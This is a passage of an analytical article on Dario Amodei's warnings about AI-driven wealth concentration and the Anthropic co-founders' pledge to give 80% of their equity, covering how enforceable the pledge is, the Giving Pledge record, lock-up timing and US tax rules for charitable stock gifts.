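This is the best-supported part of Amodei's argument, but it doesn't show that AI is the cause. Much of Musk's fortune comes from cars and rockets, though AI has probably contributed more to recent gains. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, Angelo (2026) cited a Financial Times estimate that US technology billionaires gained $550 billion in 2025 during record investment in AI. Fore reported Oxfam figures showing that billionaires' wealth worldwide rose 16% that year to $18.3 trillion. Rising share prices can produce gains like these before AI has replaced many workers, and falling prices can reverse them.

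### How wealth becomes political power

Amodei distinguishes this problem from job losses and from inequality in general. He argues that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population as a whole. A government has good reason to listen to people whose work and taxes keep the country running, and workers can strike if it doesn't. If AI did most of the work, a strike would have little effect, while the owners of AI could still fund campaigns, hire lobbyists and decide where to invest. People could still vote, but they would lose much of the bargaining power that has helped make governments respond to them.

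He says little about this because others have written about it, and gives more detail on a problem he thinks has already begun. Data center construction accounts for a substantial part of US economic growth, which ties the government's political interests to the technology companies' financial ones. Amodei sees the effects in those companies' reluctance to criticize the government and in the government's support for what he calls extreme anti-regulatory policies on AI.

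Some evidence supports a link between wealth and politics. Krugman cites a New York Times analysis which found that 300 billionaires supplied 19% of political contributions in the 2024 election. That figure doesn't show how often the donors got the policies they wanted. It also can't test Amodei's prediction that workers will lose bargaining power, which would be a new problem, unlike the familiar influence of money in politics.

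Some critics of the industry share part of this concern. In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) worry that public opposition to data centers distracts from AI companies' concentrated power and their political and financial influence. Amodei also thinks data center bans would miss the real problem, though he has an obvious interest in avoiding such bans.

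### Where the pledge appears in the essay

In his most quoted line on the subject, Amodei warns of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". He is describing an economy that AI is quickly taking over, that is growing by 10% to 20% a year, and in which individuals hold fortunes equal to a noticeable fraction of GDP. In that situation, he writes, people should worry about this concentration rather than about innovation. He says he isn't against people making a lot of money, since under normal conditions this may encourage growth. He doesn't define what it would mean for society to break, but the surrounding paragraphs are about citizens losing influence over their government.

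The pledge comes four paragraphs before that sentence, under a different heading. It is in the discussion of lost jobs, where Amodei lists five responses:

1. collecting better data on jobs;
2. steering business customers toward new products rather than layoffs;
3. looking after companies' own employees;
4. giving by wealthy people;
5. taxation.

Amodei mentions the co-founders' pledge under the fourth item in a list of five, all of which he describes as ways to buy time. He turns to the concentration of economic power after the list.

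Press coverage brought the two passages closer together. The headline of Fore's article put the pledge directly before the "break society" quotation. Angelo wrote that the founders made their pledge amid fears about what concentrated wealth could do to society. Kahn followed the essay's order more closely and described the pledge along with help for people who might lose their livelihoods.

Amodei presents giving as a partial answer to concentrated wealth, so the press had some basis for linking the pledge to that concern. At the end of his discussion of concentrated power, he writes that a revival of private philanthropy could help with both that problem and lost jobs. He recalls that Rockefeller and the steelmaker Andrew Carnegie felt a strong obligation to give back, and says that people leading the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power". But he doesn't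 mention the pledge again there, and he never says that the founders made it because they feared a broken society.

### The case that he overstates the danger

Amodei's full scenario happens only if AI replaces most human work without creating enough new jobs, a few owners keep a large part of the gains, and those owners use their money to overpower democratic government. If each of these three conditions had a 50% chance, independent of the others, the whole scenario would have a one in eight chance.

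American society survived the Gilded Age, which is another reason to doubt that concentrated wealth would break it now. Very rich people had great influence over politics then, but voters and their representatives still managed to restrain them. The US government broke up Rockefeller's Standard Oil in 1911, and a constitutional amendment allowed a federal income tax in 1913. AI companies also have many more owners than stories about their founders suggest. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold about 9% of its fully diluted shares, and anybody with a brokerage account has been able to buy shares since November.

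These objections are serious, but each has a good reply. The three conditions affect one another, so multiplying their chances gives too low a result. If AI replaces most workers, its owners are likely to become richer and the workers to lose political leverage. The reforms of the early 20th century came when industry still needed millions of workers, and Amodei fears that people would no longer have that leverage. Anyone may buy Anthropic stock, but people who live paycheck to paycheck can't buy much of it, and those who have just lost a job are especially unlikely to have savings to invest.

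The history suggests that timing matters a lot. If voters can tax or regulate AI companies while the economy still needs most people's work, the outcome predicted in the last step of the argument may never happen. Amodei seems to agree, since he wants governments to act early.

Other critics question his motives. Quartz described the essay as partly a positioning statement, in which a billionaire asks society to restrain a technology his own company is racing to build. Kahn called it both a very long marketing message and a sincere call to action, and noted that Anthropic's reputation for safety has helped it win business customers. But in a podcast interview that Angelo reported in February, Amodei insisted that warning about risks is not in Anthropic's commercial interest.

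Both positions have some merit. A prediction that AI will soon do most office work makes Anthropic's product sound extremely valuable. It's harder to see how the company gains from a warning that its owners may become too rich, particularly when Amodei also calls for higher taxes. His motives don't determine whether he is right. Nolan says Anthropic took one of his books to train its models, but he still argues in *Minimum Standards for Taking AI Seriously* that people should judge the dangers separately from their opinion of Amodei.

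Semafor's *Pick your poison in the AI apocalypse* suggested that Amodei might be exaggerating the threat from AI, and contrasted his warning with one from Vlad Tenev, chief executive of the trading company Robinhood. Tenev was more worried about public anger at concentrated wealth, and Semafor thought he was certainly right that the AI race is feeding it. The two men disagree less than this contrast implies, because Amodei also warns of public anger and possible civil unrest. He tells billionaires that they will get a bad tax "designed by a mob" if they resist a sensible one.

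### What Amodei has said since January

Amodei has returned to the subject several times and has spoken more directly about people in his own position. In the February podcast interview, he said there was "a certain randomness" to who leads fast-growing AI companies. He was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had become concentrated, and said it had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident".

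In June, Amodei put the economic argument a little more cautiously in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He called lasting job losses a decent possibility and wrote that everyone should do as much as they can to prevent them. He still feared that the economy could get stuck with extremely fast growth and extreme inequality. He also warned that companies sometimes grow strong enough to capture the state, as in the Gilded Age, or to behave like states themselves, as the East India Company did. He doubted that it was safe to leave AI entirely to either companies or governments, and proposed giving the government the power to block the release of dangerous models.

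In September he said he was uncomfortable with private companies building AI at all (Bolt, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*, in the conservative news site Townhall). When a CBS interviewer asked whether he would hand Anthropic over to the government, he replied that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company. He preferred "some kind of joint governance" by several democratically elected governments, which he said would take years to arrange.

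The most recent dispute began on November 25, when Axios reported that some people at Anthropic thought humanity should eventually give some decision-making power to highly advanced AI. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never give up self-determination for the sake of efficiency or security (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

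Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, found this hard to reconcile with Amodei's conduct. Lovely argues that nobody voted on whether companies should build machines to replace human labour, and that Amodei has in effect made that decision for everyone else. Lovely also sees no sign that Amodei would ever accept being fully subordinate to any government. That seems too strong, because the June proposal would let a government stop Anthropic from releasing a model. But Lovely's main objection still applies, because the proposal would not let the public decide whether Anthropic should build such a model at all.

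Amodei's own power depends on more than his money. In June he cited Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, as an example of the checks AI companies need. The trust can elect a majority of the board. But after reading the S-1, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through their special share, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

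## What the pledge commits the founders to, and how often such pledges are kept

Amodei and Anthropic have worded the founders' pledge differently. In his January essay, Amodei wrote that the co-founders had pledged to donate "80% of our wealth". In the S-1, as Sataua reported, Anthropic told investors that each co-founder had promised to "dedicate 80% of their personal equity in Anthropic" to philanthropic causes. The two amounts are almost the same for now, because Anthropic stock is about 99% of each founder's wealth. The difference will grow as the founders sell shares and invest the money elsewhere.

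### Wealth or shares

Suppose Ana's only wealth is 200 shares of an invented company, Larch, worth $2,000 each. Whether she promises 80% of her wealth or 80% of her Larch shares, she has promised $320,000. She then sells 100 shares for $200,000 and puts the money into an index fund. (For simplicity, she pays no tax and the fund's value doesn't change.) Her wealth is still $400,000, so 80% of it is still $320,000. But she has only 100 Larch shares left, and 80% of those is worth $160,000.

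Ana might also have meant 80% of the shares she held on the day she made the promise, which is 160 shares. She has kept only 100, so she would have to give the value of the other 60 in cash. The table compares the three readings.

| Ana's position | Her wealth | 80% of her wealth | 80% of the shares she still has | 80% of the shares she had at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale, at $2,000 a share | $400,000 | $320,000 | $320,000 | $320,000 |
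| After selling half, at $2,000 | $400,000 | $320,000 | $160,000 | $320,000 |
| Later, if the price doubles to $4,000 | $600,000 | $480,000 | $320,000 | $640,000 |
| Later, if the price halves to $1,000 | $300,000 | $240,000 | $80,000 | $160,000 |

If the price doubles, the promise of 160 shares costs more than Ana has.

The founders have already started selling shares, and each received $280.4 million before fees and tax in the November offering. Under the essay's wording, 80% of what is left after tax should go to charity, but the S-1's wording may not require this if "personal equity" means the shares a founder still owns. About $1.6 billion of the seven founders' combined pledge, before tax, depends on which wording applies and how "personal equity" is read. The Associated Press's figure of $112 billion includes 80% of the shares the founders sold.

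In an extreme case, a founder with $20 billion of Anthropic stock could sell $18 billion of it, give away 80% of the remaining $2 billion, and claim to have kept the S-1's version of the promise with a gift of $1.6 billion. There is no sign that any founder plans this. The essay's version is still the better test of the founders' conduct, because selling shares doesn't reduce the amount pledged.

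Amodei also wrote "donate", while the S-1 uses "dedicate", a word Anthropic applies loosely. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic's October announcement of its Public Benefit Fund, counted the fund's shares among those Anthropic was dedicating to the public good, although the fund is a company Anthropic wholly owns. Founders could perhaps "dedicate" shares in the same sense by moving them into companies they own and using those companies for charitable spending.

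A smaller question is whether past gifts count toward the 80%. Amodei has already put 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds. If they count, he has about 191.6 million shares left to give, measured from his September holding. If the 80% applies only to what he owned after that gift, he has 192.5 million left. The difference is worth about $76 million at the offering price, which is small relative to his wealth.

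### What neither version settles

Anthropic acknowledges in the S-1 that the timing, amounts and recipients of the gifts are undecided, according to Canelakes. Both versions of the promise leave out four things that a charity would want to know:

- the date by which the founders will have given the money, or whether they may leave it in their wills;
- who will receive it, and whether a founder's own foundation counts;
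- the day on which to measure the 80%;
- how the public will learn what each founder has given.

The amount owed under a promise of 80% of a founder's wealth depends heavily on the day that wealth is measured, because a founder's fortune can change by billions of dollars within days. The date matters much less if the founder hands over four-fifths of his shares. It's also unclear whether a founder who gives early owes more if he later gets richer. A founder who gives away $16 billion of a $20 billion fortune has kept the promise that day, but if the remaining $4 billion later grows to $20 billion, he might owe charity another $16 billion.

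Other very rich donors have made more specific pledges. Bill Gates announced in May 2025 that he would give 99% of his Microsoft stock to his foundation over 20 years and then close the foundation. In 2006 Warren Buffett, who then ran Berkshire Hathaway, set aside $36 billion of its stock, 83% of his wealth at the time, and began giving the Gates Foundation 5% of the remaining balance every year. He also required the foundation to spend each year's gift by the end of the next year, in addition to the legally required minimum payout. *The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025), a study of billionaires' promises, describes both plans.

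Even a donor with a detailed plan can change who receives the money. Buffett announced in 2024 that the Gates Foundation would get nothing more after his death, and that the rest of his estate would go into a charitable trust for his children to distribute. He still planned to give the money away, but a charity that had counted on his estate would have lost it.

### The pledge before the essay

Most people first heard of the pledge in January 2026, but Anthropic's October announcement, quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), says the co-founders "pledged to donate 80% of their equity holdings" when they founded the company. If so, they made the promise around 2021, when their equity was worth very little, and long before the funding talks that were about to double their wealth when Amodei published his essay. Keeping the promise now costs each of them about $16 billion.

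The claim that the pledge dates from Anthropic's founding rests mainly on the company's own word, but reports of the pledge did circulate privately. A commenter on a forum popular with effective altruists, who try to use evidence to find the causes where money does the most good, passed on a claim that all the founders had pledged 80% of their equity. The commenter had it from another user, who had it from somebody at Anthropic, and added that the pledge was apparently not legally binding. The commenter also put each founder's wealth at $3.7 billion, Forbes's figure before the February round, so the comment probably dates from around the time of the essay or earlier.

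This evidence is third-hand and would be weak on its own, but it matches what Anthropic later told investors about the percentage, the lack of legal force and the reference to equity. The founders therefore probably promised 80% of their shares from the start, and Amodei probably used "wealth" loosely.

There is better evidence that some of the founders cared about charity before they had much money. Jared Kaplan has said publicly that when he and Amodei were doctoral students, they shared a car to an event for holders of an academic fellowship and spent the drive discussing how to investigate which charitable causes do the most good. "We had so much largesse to, sort of, disperse," he joked in April 2025, as Pollard (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

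In June 2010, Amodei also wrote a guest post about his previous year's donations for the blog of GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities. A forum commenter said that he had given $10,000 to GiveWell alone, a large sum for a graduate student. Other commenters wrote that one of the Amodeis joined Giving What We Can in 2010, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income, and that Daniela Amodei has been active on GiveWell's board. The commenters' accounts don't concern the 80% pledge, but they make it less likely that the founders invented an interest in giving when they became billionaires.

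### Why no charity could sue

Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its S-1 and states that they are not legally binding, Canelakes reported. A founder can therefore cancel or reduce their pledge without anyone's permission. The seven founders pledged separately, so if one withdraws, the other six pledges still stand.

Anthropic had sounded more certain in its October announcement, eight days before the S-1 became public. It wrote that roughly 20% of its shares "will be dedicated to the public good". Token Runner points out that Anthropic gave no breakdown of the 20%, but the founders held about 10% of the company in September, and 80% of that is 8%. So about two-fifths of the shares Anthropic said would be dedicated depend on promises that the founders may revoke.

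American courts sometimes force people to pay what they have promised to charity. State contract law governs these cases, and by default a promise of a gift is not binding because the donor gets nothing in exchange, or no *consideration* in legal terms. A charity can usually win by showing either that it gave the donor something, such as her name on a building, or that it reasonably relied on the promise, for example by signing a construction contract.

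In 1921 Mary Yates Johnston promised Allegheny College in Pennsylvania $5,000, payable after her death. She paid $1,000 early and then changed her mind. When she died the college sued her estate for the rest, and in 1927 New York's highest court ruled in its favour. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that the college had taken on a duty to maintain a memorial fund in her name when it accepted the $1,000, and that this duty was enough consideration to make the whole promise binding.

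A Massachusetts synagogue, by contrast, failed to collect a promised gift. A dying man told its rabbi several times, in front of witnesses, that he would give $25,000. The synagogue planned to turn a storage room into a library named after him and put the money in its budget. In 1989 the state's highest court held that his estate owed nothing, because the synagogue had given him nothing in return and had not relied on the promise enough just by budgeting for the money.

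The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, proposes making a pledge to a charity binding even if the charity hasn't relied on it. Iowa's courts have accepted this rule, but most states have not.

Even under Iowa's rule, a lawsuit to enforce the Anthropic founders' pledge would probably fail. Allegheny College and the synagogue could each point to a promise made to them, but the founders have promised money to "philanthropic causes", so no single charity has a claim. A charity that hired staff in the hope of receiving the money would struggle to show that its reliance was reasonable, because the S-1 states that the pledges are revocable. State attorneys general supervise money that already belongs to charities, and the founders still own their shares. A judge enforcing the pledge would also have to decide how much each founder owed, to whom, and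 by when.

Shareholders, by contrast, can sue a company over misleading statements in an S-1. But they would be seeking compensation for their own losses, and could not make a founder give to charity. The words "voluntary" and "revocable" also make it hard for shareholders to claim they were misled, which may be why Anthropic's lawyers included those words.

A founder could make the pledge binding by signing a contract with a particular charity. The contract would state the number of shares, the delivery dates and what the charity would do in return, and it would make the founder's estate responsible if the founder died first. Members of Founders Pledge, a charity that works with entrepreneurs, sign a similar legally binding promise to donate part of what they personally receive when they sell their companies. A will is less binding because its writer can usually change it at any time.

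He could also just give the shares away. Once a charity, private foundation or donor-advised fund owns them irrevocably, nobody has to enforce anything.

US tax rules give donors who plan to give through a private foundation an innocent reason not to sign a binding pledge. The foundation generally can't pay a debt that its donor personally owes, and a legally binding pledge is such a debt. If Jack Clark signed a contract to give a university $1 billion, a foundation he had funded could not normally make the payment for him. The founders may also have wanted to stay free to change their minds, and an outsider can't tell which reason mattered more to them.

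### The shares Amodei has already given

The best public evidence of giving under the pledge is Amodei's transfer of 4.6 million shares to donor-advised funds. Lichtenberg reported that Amodei can't take the shares back but still votes them under agreements with the funds.

The shares Amodei has given away were worth about $271 million at the Series H price, $382 million at the $83 offering price, and about $571 million at the December 4 record. Very few people have ever given so much, but it is only 1.9% of the shares he would have if he had kept them all, and 2.3% of the 196 million shares he would need to give to reach 80%.

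The money may not have reached any working charity yet. Donor-advised funds have no annual payout requirement, as Canelakes notes, so shares can stay in them for years.

The other six co-founders may also have given away shares without the S-1 showing it. Amodei's donated shares appear there because he still controls their votes. A co-founder who gave away shares and kept no control over their votes would have a lower total. Sam McCandlish held about 10 million fewer shares than the average of the other six. Gifts could explain that, but so could private sales or a smaller initial stock award.

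Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that at least one co-founder would donate within weeks to a government-backed savings programme for children, according to Pollard.

### The record of the Giving Pledge

The founders have given only a small part of what they promised, so the behaviour of earlier donors is a useful guide. The closest precedent is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Warren Buffett and Melinda French Gates started in 2010. Its signers promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or when they die. Like the Anthropic pledge, it is voluntary, and its administrators don't track who has given what.

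Collins and colleagues tried to fill that gap for the Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington research group. By 2025, 256 individuals, couples and families had signed, 194 of them from the United States. The researchers concentrated on the 57 American signers from 2010, who had had 15 years to act, and the 22 American signers who had died, whatever year they signed. They counted each couple or family as one signer and used foundations' tax returns, press releases and news reports to estimate gifts.

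They measured fulfilment like this:

*share given = gifts ÷ (gifts + current wealth)*

For signers who had died, the calculation used their wealth at death and included bequests. A signer who reached 50% had fulfilled the pledge. Laura and John Arnold had given an estimated $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left, so they had given 62% of the combined total.

| Group | Signers | Gave at least half | Average share given |
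|---|---|---|---|
| American signers of 2010 who were still billionaires | 32 | 1 | 17.8% |
| American signers who had died | 22 | 8 | 43% |

The Arnolds were the only ones in the first group to give away at least half, and their 62% would fall short of an 80% pledge, which requires donors to give away four times as much as they keep.

Collins and colleagues think many signers have fallen behind because their fortunes grew faster than they could give. The 32 billionaires had $908 billion between them, 283% more than in 2010, or 166% more after inflation. They put the growth at almost 19% a year, but they got that figure by dividing 283% by 15 years. With compounding, the rate is about 9.4%. At that rate, a $20 billion fortune grows by about $1.9 billion in a year, so an owner who gives away less than that ends the year richer.

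Of the estimated $206 billion that the 2010 signers gave, $164 billion went to private foundations, which the donor or the donor's family usually controls. But in 2023, the foundations that living signers had set up paid out a median of 9.2% of their assets, above the legal minimum of 5%.

### Problems with the count

The study's most quoted result is that only one living couple has fulfilled the pledge. This is unfair to the other signers, because they have until they die to fulfill it, so a healthy 60-year-old who has given away 20% of her fortune hasn't broken it.

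The sample also makes the living signers look worse because it includes only those who are still billionaires, which leaves out anyone who gave away enough to fall below $1 billion. Of the 43 signers from 2010 who were still alive, 11 had fallen below that level, and Collins and colleagues attribute seven of those drops largely to giving. Some of the seven may well have given away more than 50% of their wealth.

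Another problem with the formula is that it counts past gifts at their original value but wealth at today's value. Someone who had $10 billion in 2010 and immediately gave away half would score only 25% if the remaining $5 billion has since tripled. Warren Buffett also scores 25%, because he has donated about $55 billion and still has $162 billion, yet he began in 2006 by setting aside more than four-fifths of his fortune. One could reply that donors should give away half of the later growth too. Neither the Giving Pledge nor the Anthropic founders' pledge sets a date for measuring wealth, which would settle the question.

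The estimate has other errors, some making it too low and others too high. Donor-advised funds don't disclose their donors, and many people give anonymously, so the true total of gifts is probably higher than the estimate. But the method also counts money as given once it reaches a donor's own foundation, even if no working charity has received any of it.

The results for signers who have died are more informative, because they can't catch up later, but the published figures for them are inconsistent. The study counts eight who fulfilled the pledge and 13 who didn't, which leaves one of the 22 unaccounted for. It also gives the combined wealth of all 22 at death as $43.4 billion, but puts 14 of them at $59 billion. Some estates are still being settled, so the number who reach half may rise.

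The study comes from the Institute for Policy Studies, which eJewishPhilanthropy's *SURVEY SAYS* describes as generally critical of the policies that allow extreme wealth. On its summary page, the institute argues for taxing large fortunes so that they don't build up. Chuck Collins, the lead author, is an heir to the Oscar Mayer meat business who gave his inheritance away, according to Fortune (2025). He doesn't want the Giving Pledge to close, and told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that its officials should work out how it could live up to its potential.

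The institute has published its data, and despite these objections it is probably right that fewer than half of the signers who have died gave what they promised. The average of 43% is more encouraging than the count of eight in 22, because it means that many who missed the target still gave a good deal. Without one man who gave everything, the average would still be about 40%.

### A promise kept and a promise broken

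That man was Chuck Feeney, who made his money from airport duty-free shops and gave away more than $8 billion before he died in 2023. His example helped inspire the Giving Pledge, and Gates recalled Feeney telling him to ask people to give as much as possible instead of half.

In 1984, Feeney secretly transferred his stake in the duty-free business to his foundation, so much of the growth in its value after that belonged to charity. When he joined the Giving Pledge in 2011, he had little wealth left to pledge. His foundation spent all its money and closed in 2020.

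Sam Bankman-Fried signed in 2022, when he was one of the best-known donors in effective altruism and was worth more than $10 billion on paper. Most of that was his stakes in FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he ran, and in related businesses. FTX went bankrupt that November, and his fortune disappeared within days. The staff of his main grant-making fund resigned, warning that the fund probably couldn't pay many of the grants it had promised. He is now serving a 25-year sentence for fraud.

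Nobody has accused Anthropic's founders of anything similar, and Anthropic sells a product that millions of people use. But nearly all their wealth is in one company, as Bankman-Fried's was. A founder who sincerely means to give away 80% can still give very little if the stock collapses first. Feeney avoided most of that risk by giving early.

Signers can also change their minds. The technology investor Peter Thiel reportedly urged Elon Musk to abandon the Giving Pledge, arguing that Bill Gates would pass the money to "left-wing nonprofits" (Fortune, 2026). Only concern for his reputation would stop Musk from doing so, and the same is true of the Anthropic founders and their pledge.

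### Whether these founders will do better

Some of the sharpest doubts about the founders come from effective altruists, who might be expected to trust them. One commenter pointed out that billionaires talk all the time about the good they will do, and that people rarely keep pledges like this one. He added that the founders have distanced themselves from effective altruism and said almost nothing about it in public for years. He would have been more impressed if they had sold $1 billion of stock between them and given it all away. In November they sold almost $2 billion of stock. Whether most of that money goes to charity will be an early sign of how they mean to treat the pledge.

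Others worry more about delay than bad faith. Giving away billions takes a lot of thought, and people who run an AI company have little time. The founders might put it off until the most important years of AI development are over. They might also decide that their money does more good, or gives them more influence, if it stays in Anthropic while it competes with rivals. Several people on these forums have suggested pressing the founders to make their pledges legally binding.

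Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, sees some reason to expect faster giving from this generation. He told Pollard that people who got rich from AI feel both "extreme peril" and great promise, which should give them more urgency than earlier donors had. He also said that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

Amodei's own forecasts support Soskis's point. If powerful AI is only a year or two away, money for people who lose their jobs will be far more useful soon than in 2050, and a donor who believes this has little excuse for leaving all his giving to his will. The founders' early interest in charity also counts in their favour, since most billionaires were not researching the best charities as students.

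Seven founders made the pledge, so if one dies early, quarrels with the others or loses interest, the rest can still give. They are friends and colleagues at the same company, though, so they are likely to speed up or slow down their giving together. Keeping the promise would still leave each of them rich, with about $4 billion at the offering price.

The founders will probably do better than the typical signer of the Giving Pledge, but they could do so and still fall well short of 80%. If they gave away 40% of their September holdings, about the share that the average deceased signer gave away, charities would receive $56 billion at the offering price. That would be half of what the founders promised, but close to the estimated $58 billion that Gates and French Gates have given.

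The same sceptical commenter offered an even bet that Amodei would report less than $1 billion in donations before June 2027, counting gifts to any registered charity, which seems to include the organisations that run donor-advised funds. At a share price of $114.44, the shares he has already given are worth about $526 million. To reach $1 billion, he would need to give roughly 4.1 million more shares, less than 2% of those he has left, though the lock-up may limit how many he can transfer by then. Donations of $1 billion would still be less than 5% of what he pledged.

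## How pledged shares become donations

A founder's pledged share funds charitable work only after the lock-up ends, the founder gives the share away, the new owner sells it, and a working charity receives the money. The founders can probably begin giving away large amounts of stock in May 2027, but US law allows the later steps to take decades.

### When the founders can give

The founders have the longest lock-up of any Anthropic shareholders, up to 365 days from November 18, 2026, Canelakes reported. It may end sooner, after Anthropic publishes its results for the third quarter of 2027, but probably by only a few weeks, because companies usually publish those results in late October or early November.

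The founders can sell or donate part of their stock much earlier. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026), which cites the final prospectus, reports that 29% of each founder's shares will be released about 180 days after the debut, around mid-May. For Dario Amodei that would be 69 million shares, worth $5.7 billion at the offering price of $83. If he donated all of them, he could fulfil more than a third of his pledge that month. Together, the seven founders could sell or donate about 482 million shares, worth $40 billion.

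It isn't clear whether the founders can give shares away before then. Lock-up agreements often permit gifts if the recipient accepts the same restrictions. But Pollard reported that many Anthropic employees can't sell or gift most of their shares until spring, so Anthropic's terms may be stricter than usual. He didn't say whether the founders face the same ban. Even if they can give shares early, a charity bound by the same lock-up couldn't sell them any sooner than the founders could. An early gift would still commit the founder, who couldn't take the shares back.

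The lock-up doesn't cover cash. Each founder has roughly $176 million left from the November offering after tax, so the seven could give away about $1.2 billion today. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said to expect the donation to children's savings accounts within weeks, and it may well come from this money.

*Shares Eligible for Future Sale*, the law firm Cooley's model text for prospectuses, lists other restrictions that apply alongside the lock-up, including a securities regulation called Rule 144 and the company's insider trading policy. Rule 144 limits what an insider can sell in any three months to 1% of the outstanding shares of that class or the average weekly trading volume, whichever is larger. One percent of Anthropic's Class A stock is about 77 million shares. For six months after a gift, the recipient's sales count toward the founder's limit. Anthropic trades so heavily that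 the weekly volume will probably be larger than 1%, so the rule probably wouldn't slow down a single founder much. It could matter more if all seven founders coordinated their sales, because the limit would then apply to their combined sales.

### Four places to put the shares

Founders can give shares directly to a working charity, such as a university or a group that distributes malaria nets. They can also give them to a donor-advised fund or a private foundation and decide later which charities to support. Or they can move them into a limited liability company (LLC) that they own, as Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan did when they set up the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative in 2015.

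| Route | Who controls the money | Required payout | What the public can see | When a working charity gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct gift | The charity, subject to any conditions in the gift | None | The charity's total income, but usually not its donors' names | At once |
| Donor-advised fund | The sponsoring charity in law, and the donor in practice | None | The sponsor's combined grants, but not who recommended them | Whenever the donor recommends a grant |
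| Private foundation | A board that the donor usually picks | About 5% of assets a year | Assets, grants and large donors, in a yearly tax return | Gradually, often without an end date |
| LLC | The founder | None | Almost nothing | Whenever the founder chooses |

Moving shares into an LLC isn't a donation. The founder still owns the LLC and can take the shares back, and gets no tax deduction until the LLC gives something to a charity. But the LLC may invest in businesses or pay for political campaigns, which a private foundation may not do. Only the LLC's grants should therefore count toward the pledge.

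A donor-advised fund is quick to set up and needs no staff. The sponsoring charity owns the shares and may refuse the donor's advice, but rarely does. Anthropic already works with sponsors such as Daffy for its employees' gifts, according to Pollard. But outsiders can't trace a gift through one of these funds to the charity that finally receives it. Amodei could recommend grants from his 4.6 million donated shares for the rest of his life, or never recommend any, and the public might not be able to tell the difference.

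A foundation has to disclose more and meet a 5% minimum payout every year. But its reasonable running costs count toward that minimum, and so do its payments into donor-advised funds, where the money can again sit undistributed. If the foundation's investments earn more than 5% a year, it can pay the minimum forever and keep growing.

The founders may also have to avoid pooling their gifts. Section 4943 of the US tax code bars a foundation and its main donors from together owning more than 20% of a company's voting stock, and the same limit applies to donor-advised funds. Foundations that hold no more than 2% are exempt. Each founder's pledged shares are about 1.4% of Anthropic's outstanding stock, so a separate foundation for each founder would probably qualify. A joint foundation would hold about 10%, and its donors would control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, so it would normally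 have to sell most of the stock within five years.

The one good source of information on gifts by Dario and Daniela Amodei is Form 4, a public document filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Company directors and senior officers must use it to report a gift of stock within two business days. Both Amodeis have filed the form for their November sales, Novaknown reported. Their filings will show how many shares they give and when, though not necessarily to whom. The other five co-founders may not have to file. Novaknown counts only eight officers and directors who report their trades, and the Amodeis are the only co-founders whose filings it describes.

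### The tax rules for 2026

Someone who sells shares owes tax on the gain, which is the sale price minus what the shares cost. The founders got most of their stock when Anthropic was worth very little, so almost the whole price is gain. The top federal rate on gains from investments held for more than a year is 20%, plus a 3.8% tax on investment income. California's top rate is another 13.3%, so a founder who lives there would pay about 37.1% of the gain in tax.

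If he gives the shares away instead, he owes none of this tax. A charity or donor-advised fund can then sell them tax-free, while a private foundation pays a 1.39% tax on its gain.

The donor can also deduct the gift from his taxable income. If the shares trade on a stock exchange and he has held them for more than a year, he deducts their full market price on the day of the gift, even though he never paid tax on their increase in value. But section 170 of the code caps his deduction each year at a percentage of his income.

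| Type of gift | To a working charity or donor-advised fund | To a private foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 60% of income | 30% of income |
| Shares held for more than a year | 30% of income | 20% of income |

He can carry any excess forward for five years, after which it expires.

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act made deductions slightly less generous from 2026. Donors can now deduct only the giving that exceeds 0.5% of their income, and people in the top tax bracket lose about 5% of their remaining deductions. The Act also made the 60% limit for cash permanent.

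The listing removed a serious tax obstacle to giving shares to private foundations. Donors who give a private foundation shares in a company that isn't publicly traded can generally deduct only what they paid for them, which for these founders is close to nothing. Gifts to public charities, including donor-advised funds, don't face this restriction, which may be one reason Amodei put his 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds before the listing. While the lock-up lasts, the deduction for a gift to a foundation may still be in doubt, because the tax authorities could argue that stock the foundation can't sell has no normal market price.

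The founders also have a tax reason to give some cash before the end of December. Each has a $280 million gain from the offering in the 2026 tax year, which probably brings their income for the year to about $300 million. Each can therefore deduct up to about $180 million of cash gifts to charities or donor-advised funds, more than they have left after tax. A founder who waits until January, and whose income falls back to ordinary pay, will lose most of that deduction, because they can't deduct a gift from an earlier year's income.

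### A gift of 192.5 million shares

Suppose a founder with 240.6 million shares, which is what Amodei held in September, gives away 80% of them. That is 192.5 million shares, worth $16.0 billion at $83. (For simplicity, the shares cost him nothing, he lives in California, and he can sell any number of them at $83.)

If he gives the shares to a donor-advised fund, the fund can sell them and have the whole $16.0 billion for charity.

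If he sells first, he owes 37.1% of $16.0 billion, or $5.9 billion, in tax and has $10.1 billion left to give. But he could also deduct the cash he gives, which people often leave out when they explain why donors should give stock. The sale would raise his income for the year to about $16 billion, and he could deduct cash gifts of up to 60% of that, or $9.6 billion, from his federal taxable income. This would save him about $1.8 billion in federal tax and roughly another $1 billion in California tax. If he planned for these savings and gave the money away before the year ended, about $13 billion could go to charity.

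| What the founder does | Tax | Amount for charity |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the shares | None | $16.0 billion |
| Sells, and gives the cash in the same year | About $3 billion | About $13 billion |
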